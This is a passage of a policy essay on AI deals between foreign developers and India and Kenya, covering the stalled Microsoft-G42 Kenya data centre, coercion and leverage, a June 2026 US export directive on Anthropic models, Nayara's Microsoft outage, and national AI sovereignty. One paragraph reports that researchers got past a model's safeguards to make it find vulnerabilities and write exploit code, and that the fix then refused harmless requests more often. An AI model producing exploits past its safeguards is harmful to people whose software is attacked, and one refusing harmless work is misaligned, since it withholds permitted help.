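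The picture is less clear for India as a whole. Each user accepts or rejects the terms alone, and one user's data is worth too little to bargain over. Nobody negotiates for all 100 million users, although their combined data is worth a great deal. The Indian government could do so, for example by asking developers to publish Indian-language tests or data sets that local firms may also use. Wiaterek and Snoeij may well be right that India's market gives it leverage, but that leverage is greater before people get used to a product.

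A free offer can pay off even if few users later subscribe. If one ChatGPT Go user in twenty paid for a full year afterwards, OpenAI would take in about 240 rupees ($2.50) per free subscription. That might not cover the computing costs of the free year, in which case OpenAI has so far been subsidising its Indian users.

The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go were due to end in November 2026, and Google's offer runs into 2027. If users can then leave easily and take their saved conversations with them, it would be wrong to call these offers extraction. The charge would be more plausible if prices rose sharply after Indian competitors had left the market.

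### The Microsoft-G42 data centre in Kenya

The largest AI project proposed for Kenya has led to a dispute over risk, but so far nothing has been built. The project began in March 2024, when G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, signed a memorandum with the Kenyan developer EcoCloud to build a geothermal-powered data centre (Mungadze, 2024, *Kenya gets $1bn digital support from Microsoft, G42*). Microsoft joined in May, having just invested $1.5 billion in G42 after G42 agreed to cut its ties with China.

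The companies announced the enlarged project during Ruto's state visit to Washington. According to G42, it would lead the arrangement of an initial $1 billion for a package that included:

- a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, to run Microsoft's Azure cloud service
- an open-source AI model in Swahili and English
- a laboratory in Nairobi to help start-ups, and training for every government employee
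- new internet cables

Kenya would move public services onto the cloud and encourage state-owned companies to do the same. The data centre was to open within 24 months of the "definitive agreements". The parties planned to sign only a letter of intent that week, and no definitive agreements seem to have followed, so the 24 months may never have begun.

Construction at Olkaria had not started by September 2025, according to Semafor's *Africa's forgotten battleground in the US-China tech war* (2025). Kenya's state power company had set aside 342 hectares for a business park there. People close to the project told Semafor that 15 months after announcing the project, the partners were still looking for a business rationale. Kenyans use ChatGPT at a very high rate, but most of them can't pay much, and the government alone was too small a customer.

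Ruto has blamed a lack of electricity. The Mount Kenya Times reports that he told Kenyans in Doha in November 2025 that one data centre would need 1,000 megawatts when the country had 2,300. He repeated the point in Nairobi the following spring, warning that Kenya would have to switch off half the country. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) notes that Ruto was using the example to argue for raising $38 billion for power plants and other projects. Officials, however, told Semafor that the technology ministry had asked the Treasury for money for the project and had not got its approval.

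Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) then gave a third explanation, from people who knew about the talks. Microsoft and G42 had asked Kenya for an offtake guarantee, a promise to pay for a fixed amount of capacity every year even if it went unused. The government couldn't promise as much as Microsoft wanted, and the talks broke down. The amount is not public, and both companies declined to comment.

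### Power or money?

Kenya would not have enough power for the data centre at full size. *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center* (Thubron) puts the country's installed capacity at 3,000 to 3,200 megawatts and its record peak demand at 2,444. A data centre drawing 1,000 megawatts would raise that peak by about 40%, to more than the installed capacity.

But the companies planned to start with about 100 megawatts, which is 4% of peak demand and roughly a tenth of what the Olkaria power plants generate. That would strain the power supply but not black out half of Kenya. The $1 billion budget also fits a small first phase much better than the full project. It would buy about 26 megawatts at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a fully equipped AI site, or about 135 megawatts at the price of Tata's HyperVault campus, which probably excludes most of the chips. Ruto was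 comparing Kenya's current power supply with the full data centre, which would have needed many billions of dollars more and presumably taken many more years to build.

Money is therefore a better explanation than electricity for the failure to start. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and may have had their own reasons to talk, but their account fits what officials told Semafor about the Treasury. The two problems are also connected. A larger data centre needs more customers as well as more power, so investors want a larger guarantee.

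### How a guarantee moves risk to the state

These invented figures illustrate what Kenya was deciding. Suppose a data centre costs $80 million a year to own and run, however busy it is. It charges $1 million a year for each unit of capacity, and private customers buy 40 units. Public bodies will need 60 units if government services move online quickly, but only 10 if they move slowly. The guarantee commits the state to pay for at least 50 units.

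| $ million a year | Services move online quickly | Services move online slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's result without a guarantee | +20 | −30 |
| Company's result with a guarantee | +20 | +10 |
| State's payment without a guarantee | 60 | 10 |
| State's payment with a guarantee | 60 | 50 |
| State's payment for unused capacity, with a guarantee | 0 | 40 |

With the guarantee, the company can no longer lose money, whether services move online quickly or slowly. If they move quickly, the guarantee costs the state nothing. If they move slowly, taxpayers spend $40 million on unused computers, which turns the company's $30 million loss into a $10 million profit.

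Investors have a legitimate reason to ask for a guarantee. If both outcomes are equally likely, the company without one loses $5 million a year on average, so it won't build. It also can't move a building to another country if customers don't come. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reports that Kenya's business market is too small to justify a $1 billion facility, and that lenders increasingly want guaranteed revenue for projects in riskier countries. The state has more influence than Microsoft over how quickly ministries go online, and it often makes sense for whoever controls a risk to bear it.

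According to the same article, the request is unusual because large cloud companies do not normally ask host governments to guarantee sales. In Hyderabad, by contrast, Tata and its investors carry the risk that the building will stand empty. Kenya has more reason than most countries to be careful. The Lake Turkana wind farm was ready in 2017 but the state's transmission line was not, so Kenya had to pay the owners for electricity it could not receive. A promise to pay for years of computing would also compete with schools and hospitals for money in a budget already heavy with debt.

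Whether such a guarantee is extractive depends on what the state gets for it. In the example, it is worth an average of $20 million a year to the company and costs the state the same. The company could break even on average at a price of about $0.84 million per unit with the guarantee, but would need about $1.07 million without it. A fair contract would give the state much of that difference, through lower prices or a share of the profit in good years, and let it resell capacity it doesn't need. If Microsoft wanted both the guarantee and the full price, Kenya was right to refuse.

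Business Day counted at least 12 dealings between the Kenyan government and large technology companies since 2023, but none of the departments it asked would supply an agreement, so Kenyans cannot check the terms. One of the 12 is a memorandum that Amazon's cloud business signed in August 2026 with Konza Technopolis, a planned technology city south of Nairobi. Amazon says it covers skills and the adoption of cloud services, with no financial commitment. A deal like that carries little risk for Kenya but does not provide a data centre.

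Kenya's refusal has had a drawback. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that it would spend $329 million on expanding in South Africa, where private demand is stronger. But Kenya still has alternatives. Airtel's data-centre company, Nxtra, is building a 44-megawatt site near Nairobi, and EcoCloud was still discussing a 60-megawatt facility in May, according to Tolomia, in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling over a government payment dispute*. These smaller projects better match Kenya's actual demand.

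### Where the project stands

The government has not given up on the original plan. NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment* reports that John Tanui, the senior official at the information ministry, insisted in May 2026 that it was "not failed or withdrawn". By August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described the project as suspended. In September Microsoft appointed Angela Nganga, a government relations specialist, to run its East African business, but had still not said whether the project would go ahead, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*.

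Whitehead (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* that in October Microsoft told staff at the centre that it was ending engineering work there. The centre had 500 employees in 2024. Its developers were supposed to mentor Kenyan start-ups as part of the $1 billion package, and this mentoring needed no guarantee and very little electricity.

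## Coercion: when dependence can be used as a threat

Kenya could turn down Microsoft's terms because the data centre had not been built and no ministry relied on it. A government that already runs its clinics or tax office on a foreign company's AI model has less freedom to refuse. The company could threaten to end the service, or its home government could order the company to end it.

Coercion requires a demand and a threat to leave someone worse off than some baseline. People who disagree about whether a deal is coercive are often using different baselines without realising it.

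### Threats and offers

A robber who demands money at gunpoint makes a threat, and an employer who promises wages for work makes an offer. In "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished the two by comparing each proposal with the normal and expected course of events. Refusing a threat would leave people worse off than they would be in that course of events, and accepting an offer would leave them better off.

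"Expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what morality requires. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every morning and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This proposal is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what morality requires.

Harry Frankfurt objected that "what usually happens" is an unstable baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, recounts the example of a merchant who raises prices, which leaves customers worse off than before but only makes them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred to ask what would happen if the person making the proposal were not involved.

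Alan Wertheimer, whose test of exploitation appeared earlier, also wrote a book on coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought several baselines were useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. In AI deals, a judge wants to know what a ministry had a right to under its contract, while an official planning for emergencies wants to know what the ministry would lose.

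The table applies three baselines to three things a foreign company or government might do.

| Action | Compared with no dealings | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what the country has a right to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to sell unless the country meets a condition | Offer | Offer, unless similar customers can buy without the condition | Offer, unless the seller has a duty to supply |
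| Ending a service already in use unless the country meets a condition | Offer, unless leaving makes the country worse off than never having joined | Threat | Threat during the contract, usually an offer after it expires |
| Restricting trade, then selling relief from the restriction | Threat | Threat | Threat, unless the restriction is justified and the condition serves the same purpose |

By almost any standard, a developer that has never worked in Kenya is making an offer rather than a threat when it says it will supply the country's hospitals only if the government changes a data law. Kenya may dislike the terms, but refusing them leaves its hospitals as they were.

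Ending a service is harder to classify. If the hospitals have used a model for three years, they may have dismissed the clerks who did the work before, and the developer may hold their records. Withdrawal would then leave the hospitals worse off than if they had never signed, so it would be a threat even by Frankfurt's test.

In the last case, a government stops its companies from selling Kenya chips they would otherwise have sold, then offers a licence in return for Kenya's vote at the United Nations. This is an offer if compared with Kenya's position just after the ban, but a threat if compared with its position just before. The condition also matters. If the government feared theft, it could reasonably ask Kenya to guard the chips. A demand for a vote has nothing to do with theft, which suggests that the government imposed the ban so it could bargain over lifting it.

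### How a benefit can become leverage

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways in which sharing AI could lead to coercion. One is the trade restriction just described: a state with frontier developers blocks technology that would have spread through ordinary sales, then eases the controls for countries that sign agreements protecting its lead. The other begins with a deal that is good for the host, and has four premises:

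1. The country comes to rely on a foreign AI system for its economy or public services.
2. The supplier, or the supplier's government, can withdraw the system.
3. Losing it would hurt the country more than giving in to a demand.
4. The country believes that the threat is serious.

Dependence can be used for coercion even if nobody planned it from the start. A developer may sincerely want to help Rwanda's health ministry, and a later government in Washington may still use the ministry's dependence as a threat. The developer's good intentions are only a partial answer to the argument about coercion.

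Dennis and colleagues add that even sincere safety rules can entrench inequality. They compare such rules to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most states accepted for security but which has left a lasting division between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. A supplier might also insist on monitoring how a country uses shared computing power, which would limit the independence that the sharing was supposed to provide.

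A country could avoid dependence by using less AI, but *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that holding back carries more and greater risks because gaps in capability may grow over time. It would make little sense for a clinic that could diagnose more patients with a foreign model to refuse it because someone might later withdraw it.

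### When a threat works

A country should give in to a demand if complying would do less harm than it expects from refusing. The expected harm from refusing is the harm of losing the service multiplied by the chance that the other side carries out its threat.

Suppose a country gains $240 million a year from an AI service, and the supplier threatens to withdraw the service for a year unless the government changes a law. Changing the law would cost the country $60 million. The government thinks there is an even chance that the supplier means it. If the country has no alternative to the service, its expected loss from refusing is $120 million, so the government gives in.

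The table shows what a year-long cut-off would cost with different fallbacks. Moving to a new supplier from scratch takes four months and costs $20 million. Moving to one that already handles some of the work takes half a month and costs $10 million. An open-weight model on local computers provides three-quarters of the benefit from the first day.

| Fallback | Cost if one American developer withdraws | Cost if the US government bars all American developers |
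| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $240 million | $240 million |
| Second American supplier, not set up | $100 million | $240 million |
| Second American supplier, already in use | $20 million | $240 million |
| Open-weight model on local computers | $60 million | $60 million |

At even odds, the $60 million demand succeeds only if the cut-off would cost more than $120 million. Either kind of second supplier is therefore enough to resist a single company, but neither helps if the same government can bar both suppliers (last column). The open-weight model protects the country against both threats, though it is worse than a good second supplier when the threat comes from a single company.

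A fallback helps even if it is worse than the original. With the open-weight model, the most the country would concede falls from $120 million to $30 million. It might still give in to small demands, though a government that expects more of them should count the later ones as part of the cost of giving in to the first. If keeping the fallback ready costs $5 million a year, it is worth the money once the yearly chance of a year-long cut-off, for any reason, exceeds about 3%.

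The threat also has to be credible. Once the country has refused, cutting it off loses the supplier sales without winning a concession. If the country pays $15 million a year and the cut-off frightens away other customers worth $25 million, the supplier loses $40 million. A company will seldom want to accept that loss. A government that orders the cut-off bears little of the loss, which falls on the company, so its threats are easier to believe.

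### Does AI reverse the obsolescing bargain?

Older theories of foreign investment predicted that power would shift towards the host country. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, set out the best-known version in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mining company invests, it can choose another country, so the host offers low taxes and other generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the host can demand more. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". In 1971 Chile nationalised its largest copper mines, which American companies had partly owned.

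The owner of a data centre, like the owner of a mine, needs electricity, permits and tolerable taxes for many years, and the government influences all of them. This may be one reason Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya to guarantee payment before they built at Olkaria.

A developer that sells access to a model over the internet risks much less. It may have only a sales office in the country, while its customers retrain staff and rewrite software to suit the model. Leaving becomes more expensive for them with each year of use, so the developer's bargaining power grows.

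Power therefore shifts away from whichever party has sunk money into something that cannot move. In Hyderabad that party is Tata, which is building the HyperVault campus. OpenAI will only rent capacity there, and could press for a lower price when the contract is up for renewal. Meta is closer to the mining company in Vernon's example, because it has invested in an Indian firm and cannot remotely switch off Llama models that the firm has already copied.

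A host government could retaliate against a cut-off by seizing a data centre. The chips would lose value as newer ones appeared, and the government would need a model to run on them, though an open-weight model would be enough. The risk of seizure gives an investor some reason to oppose a cut-off, but a developer that only rents the building has little to lose.

Vernon's theory already fit fast-changing industries poorly before AI, so AI does not refute it. When Stephen Kobrin tested the theory on manufacturing in 1987, he found that host countries did not steadily gain power over foreign firms as they had in mining. A host that still needs a foreign firm's next invention has to stay on good terms with that firm. AI models are an extreme case, since customers may want a new one every few months.

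### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general customers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, and warned of criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls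 to AI models and access to them. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, without a published rule.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

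Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could do the same.

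Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, called the order a misunderstanding. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair legal process grounded in technical facts. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

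In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee, saying that it rested on an evaluation of the models' risks (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it and said that the law did not require them to. A June executive order made it voluntary for developers to show the government their models before release, and a member of Congress asked what would happen if another developer declined. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

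Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5. It noted Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick confirmed that the department had relaxed the controls, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

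Anthropic had by then added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to some future models, staff for joint work, and computing power for research.

Indian organisations still could not use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the US government had lifted the controls on both models, but the company had restored Mythos 5 only to certain American organisations and was discussing wider access with officials. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that India was still asking for access in early July.

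### Reactions in India and Africa

The order came days after Anthropic had announced its partnership with Tata Consultancy Services. In *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future* (Singh, 2026), Aakrit Vaish, who invests in Indian AI start-ups, said the order "completely changes things", and planned to encourage his companies to rely less on a few frontier developers. Vijay Rayapati, whose software company has most of its product engineers in Bengaluru, worried about competitors with all-American teams, which would get better tools if access depended on citizenship.

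Indians disagreed about the remedy. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy institute, told reporters that India had to become self-reliant in technology (Outlook Business). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, Tata's chairman, argued for concentrating on applications instead, according to another report by Outlook Business. Both men's companies sell services built on foreign models and so have a commercial interest in that approach, though it may still be right.

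S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said the government would keep seeking access to Mythos 5 but could not wait for it. According to Gupta, the ministry had begun testing critical software with other models that Krishnan considered 60–70% as capable, and was speeding up work on Indian models.

*America Switched Off My AI* (khanmjk, 2026) describes how a blogger in South Africa went to test Fable 5 and found it was no longer available, after using it as a paying customer earlier that week. Yasmine Abdillahi, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that African governments had no part in the dispute and learned about the order from the news. The models were only days old, so few institutions had come to depend on them, but Abdillahi worried that African countries would have little to fall back on if they lost access to a system they did depend on.

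*Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa’s Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) calls this kind of access "a subscription with a kill switch". It recommends that African countries run small open models for essential services and use frontier models for extra capability they could do without. European politicians reacted similarly, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, so richer countries share this vulnerability.

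### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, an Indian company, lost an American service it depended on after the European Union included it in new sanctions against Russia on 18 July 2025. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to company data. Nayara owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity and runs more than 6,000 petrol stations. Rosneft, the Russian oil company, holds 49.13% of it.

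*EU-sanctioned Indian refiner Nayara takes Microsoft to court over outage* (Verma, 2025) dates the suspension to Tuesday 22 July, while *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (PTI, 2025) dates it to Monday 28 July. The earlier date seems more likely because Nayara was already in court on the 28th. Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full, it received no warning, and neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to act.

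Nayara hired Rediff, an Indian email provider, so its staff could communicate. But Rediff could not recover old messages or files from Microsoft's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. A second supplier is much less useful if the first has the only copy of the data.

Nayara's petition to the Delhi High Court alleged breach of contract and relied on India's arbitration law, as WorldECR (2025) reports. Microsoft restored all services on the morning of 30 July, shortly before the hearing. The court closed the case, allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred and told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns. It therefore did not decide whether a company in India may suspend a customer because of European sanctions. Microsoft said it was still discussing continued service with the EU, according to Hydrocarbon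 Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

The outage was only part of Nayara's trouble. Shipowners avoided the company after the sanctions, and it had to cut production because it was running out of fuel storage. Its chief executive also resigned.

### Was either case coercion?

Neither case fits the definition of coercion against the host country, because nobody made a demand. The US government did not ask India or South Africa to do anything in return for Fable 5. Microsoft did not ask Nayara to change its behaviour, and Nayara could not have got its email back by promising to change. The EU was pressuring Russia, and Microsoft presumably wanted to protect itself from European penalties.

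The case that the US government coerced Anthropic is stronger. The government threatened penalties, Anthropic made commitments during the talks, and the government then removed the restriction. They were already in conflict because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. But if officials sincerely thought Fable 5 was dangerous, asking for better safeguards addressed that danger, much like asking a chip buyer to guard against theft. The public evidence does not settle whether the government was coercing Anthropic or responding to a danger it believed was real. Kessler's remark about "tools" was closer to an open threat, and it was aimed at other American developers.

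The two cases prove the second premise of the argument about leverage, that a foreign authority can stop a service without notice. They are weaker evidence for the third. Customers who lost Fable 5 could return to the models they had used the week before, whereas Nayara lost its everyday communications and went to court within days. A country that lost every frontier model at once would probably be closer to Nayara's position.

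Mythos 5 could become a clearer case. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant, warned in Gupta's article that access could become a bargaining tool if it is decided country by country. Bindra also thought the United States might see widespread use of Chinese models as a geopolitical signal. If an Indian ministry avoided those models for fear of losing Mythos 5, American officials would have influenced it without making any threat.

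### What might restrain a supplier

One reply from defenders of AI partnerships is that a supplier which cuts off customers will struggle to find new ones. Gupta reports that Indian companies which switch models are unlikely to switch back quickly, because they would have to repeat their tests, retrain staff and get new regulatory approvals. Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* describes Indian defence firms writing software that does not need American chips, partly because they cannot predict American licensing decisions.

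Reputation should restrain companies more than governments, for the same reason that government threats are more credible. The damage to Anthropic seems limited so far. Its Indian partners were still certifying thousands of people two months after the order, and the company is opening a lab in India.

Competition is a stronger protection, at least for firms that can switch models easily. During the suspension, an American start-up, Lindy, moved all of its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, and Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*). A bank that needs a regulator's approval for each new model could not have switched in three weeks. Krishnan wants India to have at least three or four trusted suppliers of important technologies, but if all of them are American, one order could still stop them all. Using a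 Chinese company's hosted service would expose a firm to a second foreign government. Only by running the open weights itself could the firm keep its access to a model from being shut off.

AI developers also depend on some of these countries. India had 5.8% of Anthropic's customers in 2025, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T, and it matters at least as much to OpenAI. Losing India would hurt either company's growth, and its executives would presumably lobby against an order that cut India off. Rwanda does not have this leverage. Abdillahi therefore wants African countries to negotiate access together through the African Union. She cites the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Open-source software, commercial demand and pressure from the EU eventually made the controls untenable, and African countries benefited without having shaped the outcome. Joint negotiation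 would be slow, but it needs no data centres and could start now.

### Exit and continuity clauses

A contract can make withdrawal slower and less harmful. A ministry or company that expects to rely on a model could ask for:

- several months' notice, with reasons, and normal service while it moves to another supplier
- the developer's best remaining model if one becomes unavailable, which in June 2026 would have meant an older version of Claude
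- regular copies of its data, tests and instructions, on computers it controls and in a format other software can read
- refunds of prepaid fees and a contribution to the cost of moving
- a contract with a local subsidiary that has assets in the country, and access to a local court that can act within days

Nayara had bought its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which probably made it easier to sue in Delhi. The court's speed may also have helped persuade Microsoft to restore the service, although the company never gave its reasons.

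No clause can oblige an American company to break American law, and developers will normally insist on an exception for government orders. Hosting the model locally does not avoid the problem, because export controls apply to the company and its technology wherever they are. Leaving a copy of the weights with a third party, for release in an emergency, would not be enough either. The June order covered transfers within a country as well as exports, so handing secret weights to a Kenyan ministry would have needed a licence. An open-weight model that the ministry has already downloaded is safer. As Vota points out, the ministry might miss later improvements and still need foreign chips, but it would keep the model.

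Governments can also ask each other for promises. After the June order, Krishnan raised the matter in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains that India joined in February. He said afterwards that the Americans had assured India they would not cut off technology once they had provided it (Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). But in Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI*, he described a promise to "trusted partners". Jacob Helberg, the American official he had met, spoke only of a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing models. An assurance about technology already provided would also leave the United States free to withhold the next model. A written agreement that required notice, reasons and a chance to object would protect India better.

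The best time to ask for these terms is before signing, when a ministry can still easily walk away. After signing, it should test its fallback regularly, for example by running one clinic on the open-weight model for a day and recording what stops working.

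## National sovereignty: what a country keeps and gives up

A state may be able to control how people use AI without being able to keep it running. India could ban AI from its courtrooms and American developers would have to comply, but it could not make them keep serving Indian courts if the US government told them to stop. A ministry has gained some AI sovereignty if it has tested a fallback for losing the service.

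### Five layers of control

An AI service needs data, computing power, a model, people who can operate it and enforceable laws. A joint venture with a foreign developer can give a country more control over some of these and less over others.

| Layer | What control means | What a venture can add | What it can give away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Deciding who may store, read and train on it | Local storage and better data in local languages | The right to train on citizens' data |
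| Computing power | Choosing what runs on the machines | A data centre in the country | Land and electricity, if a foreign customer books the capacity for years |
| Models | Being able to run, change and keep them | Versions adapted to local needs, perhaps with the weights | The freedom to use a competitor's model |
| Skilled operators | Having people who can run the system without the partner | Training and experience | Staff who know only one company's product |
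| Law | Making rules and enforcing them | A local company that courts can reach | Disputes that go to foreign courts, and exposure to the partner's home laws |

A service stops if any one layer fails, so strength in data cannot make up for having no model. REIL, Reliance's joint venture with Meta, is probably weakest in the legal layer, because it depends on Meta's licence. An Indian bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud is weaker in computing power and models, because Amazon runs the machines and Anthropic keeps the model weights.

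### Control does not require self-sufficiency

Almost no country could build a modern AI system alone. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) points out that the United States imports minerals for its chips, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the European Union relies on American cloud companies.

A country can still control a system made of foreign parts, though some parts are riskier to import than others. A seller cannot easily take back chips it has delivered, so an export ban mainly stops a country from expanding. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), reports that American controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. A customer using a hosted model depends on the supplier for every request, so a ban can end the service at once.

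Singh and Sengupta, of the consulting firm Accenture, model the trade-off mathematically. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data, computing power, models and "norms", meaning how well AI fits local languages and values. Spending raises each score, but by less and less. The models score also gets a bonus equal to the data score times the computing score times a constant. If the constant is 0.5 and the data score is 0.8, raising the computing score from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts the bonus from 0.04 to 0.20. A new data centre therefore helps much more in a country that already has usable data.

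The model also includes a measure of openness to foreign partners, O, from 0 to 1. With the policy weights folded into the constants, openness brings benefits of b × ln(1 + kO) and risks of c × O. The first few partnerships therefore help most, while the risk grows steadily. The best level of openness, where a little more would add as much risk as benefit, is O = b/c − 1/k. If b is 0.5, k is 10 and c is 1, the best level is 0.4. If the country halves its risk, so that c is 0.5, perhaps by keeping a tested fallback, the best level rises to 0.9, which means that a country that can survive losing a foreign partner has good reason to work with more of them.

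These numbers are only illustrative, and the overall sovereignty score is a weighted sum, so a high score for data can offset a zero for computing power. Singh and Sengupta's judgement of India is more useful. They think it has footholds in data, computing power and norms, but less control over models and no coordinated way to manage updates. Updates matter because a model that a ministry approves in January might answer differently after an update in June.

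### Real control or the appearance of it

Supporters of joint ventures compare them with importing AI services. A local owner answers to local courts. Regulators can inspect machines inside the country, and in an emergency the government could take them over. Local engineers learn to run the system and might later run a different one. India gains all of this if its firms would otherwise use the same model from a data centre in Virginia.

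Critics reply that a venture puts only the easily moved parts, the building and the data, in the host country, while the developer keeps the model, supplies the updates and obeys its own government. The host government can still announce that it has "sovereign AI", and may then see less need to pay for a fallback. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that France's digital minister has described American companies' European partnerships as "sovereignty-washing".

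Sellers profit from the "sovereign AI" label. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a figure of roughly $30 billion, or 14%, for sovereign AI's share of Nvidia's revenue, and they found the company supporting "AI factories" in 25 countries. They also reviewed the main offers from Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI. These increase domestic control over computing, data and local deployment, but they often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the sellers.

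Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that technical controls leave European customers exposed to American law. India or Rwanda could ask for the same promise.

Critics who say these ventures give the host country little control are mostly right when the developer keeps the model's weights, because the host cannot continue without its partner. A venture gives the country real control if the local firm holds the weights and may go on using them. A venture that only houses the developer's machines brings jobs, rent and some legal leverage. These may be worth having, but they should not count as control over AI.

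### The comparison with oil

Yew and colleagues argue that AI companies have turned sovereignty into a product and, as its sellers, get to define it. They compare these companies to the American and British companies that produced oil in the Middle East in the 20th century.

The Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco), which grew out of Standard Oil of California's business in Saudi Arabia, called its work a partnership. It hired historians and political scientists to write appealing accounts of how it was modernising the kingdom. These accounts suited both the company, which needed the king's support, and the king, who was extending his authority. The Iraq Petroleum Company also had a national name, but its owners were foreign firms, including Shell and the company that became BP. Nvidia now uses language similar to Aramco's when it talks about partnership and national leadership in AI.

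The Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the Iranian government's royalties with complicated formulas. Yew and colleagues argue that bargaining over the formula kept the larger question of who should control the oil out of the negotiations. In the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal ownership, but many still could not examine what the companies were doing. An Indian firm that owned 70% of a venture but could not check the AI developer's fees would have much the same problem.

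The oil companies also passed on limited know-how. British firms trained local workers mainly to be more productive, and the producing countries still needed foreign experts after they nationalised the industry. When Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, it gained little from ownership because the British technicians left and a boycott kept most of the oil off the market. Exports recovered only after a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister.

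Yet the history of oil gives supporters of joint ventures some encouragement. Yew and colleagues note that the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, set out in a 1962 United Nations resolution, helped replace the old concessions with joint ventures. Saudi Arabia bought a quarter of Aramco in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. Because it took over gradually, it kept the company's customers and many of its experts. Reliance already owns 70% of REIL, but buying the rest would not give it Meta's models.

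Yew and colleagues acknowledge that oil companies came to buy a resource while AI companies come to sell one, but they reply that the host still supplies data, electricity and labour. This is true, although the host's bargaining position is much weaker than an oil producer's. Saudi Arabia could withhold oil the world needed, while Kenya can withhold little except its own purchases. Nationalisation would also achieve less, because an oil well can produce for decades and a seized model would soon be out of date. On the other hand, a country can copy an open-weight model without negotiating with the company, and oil producers had no comparable option.

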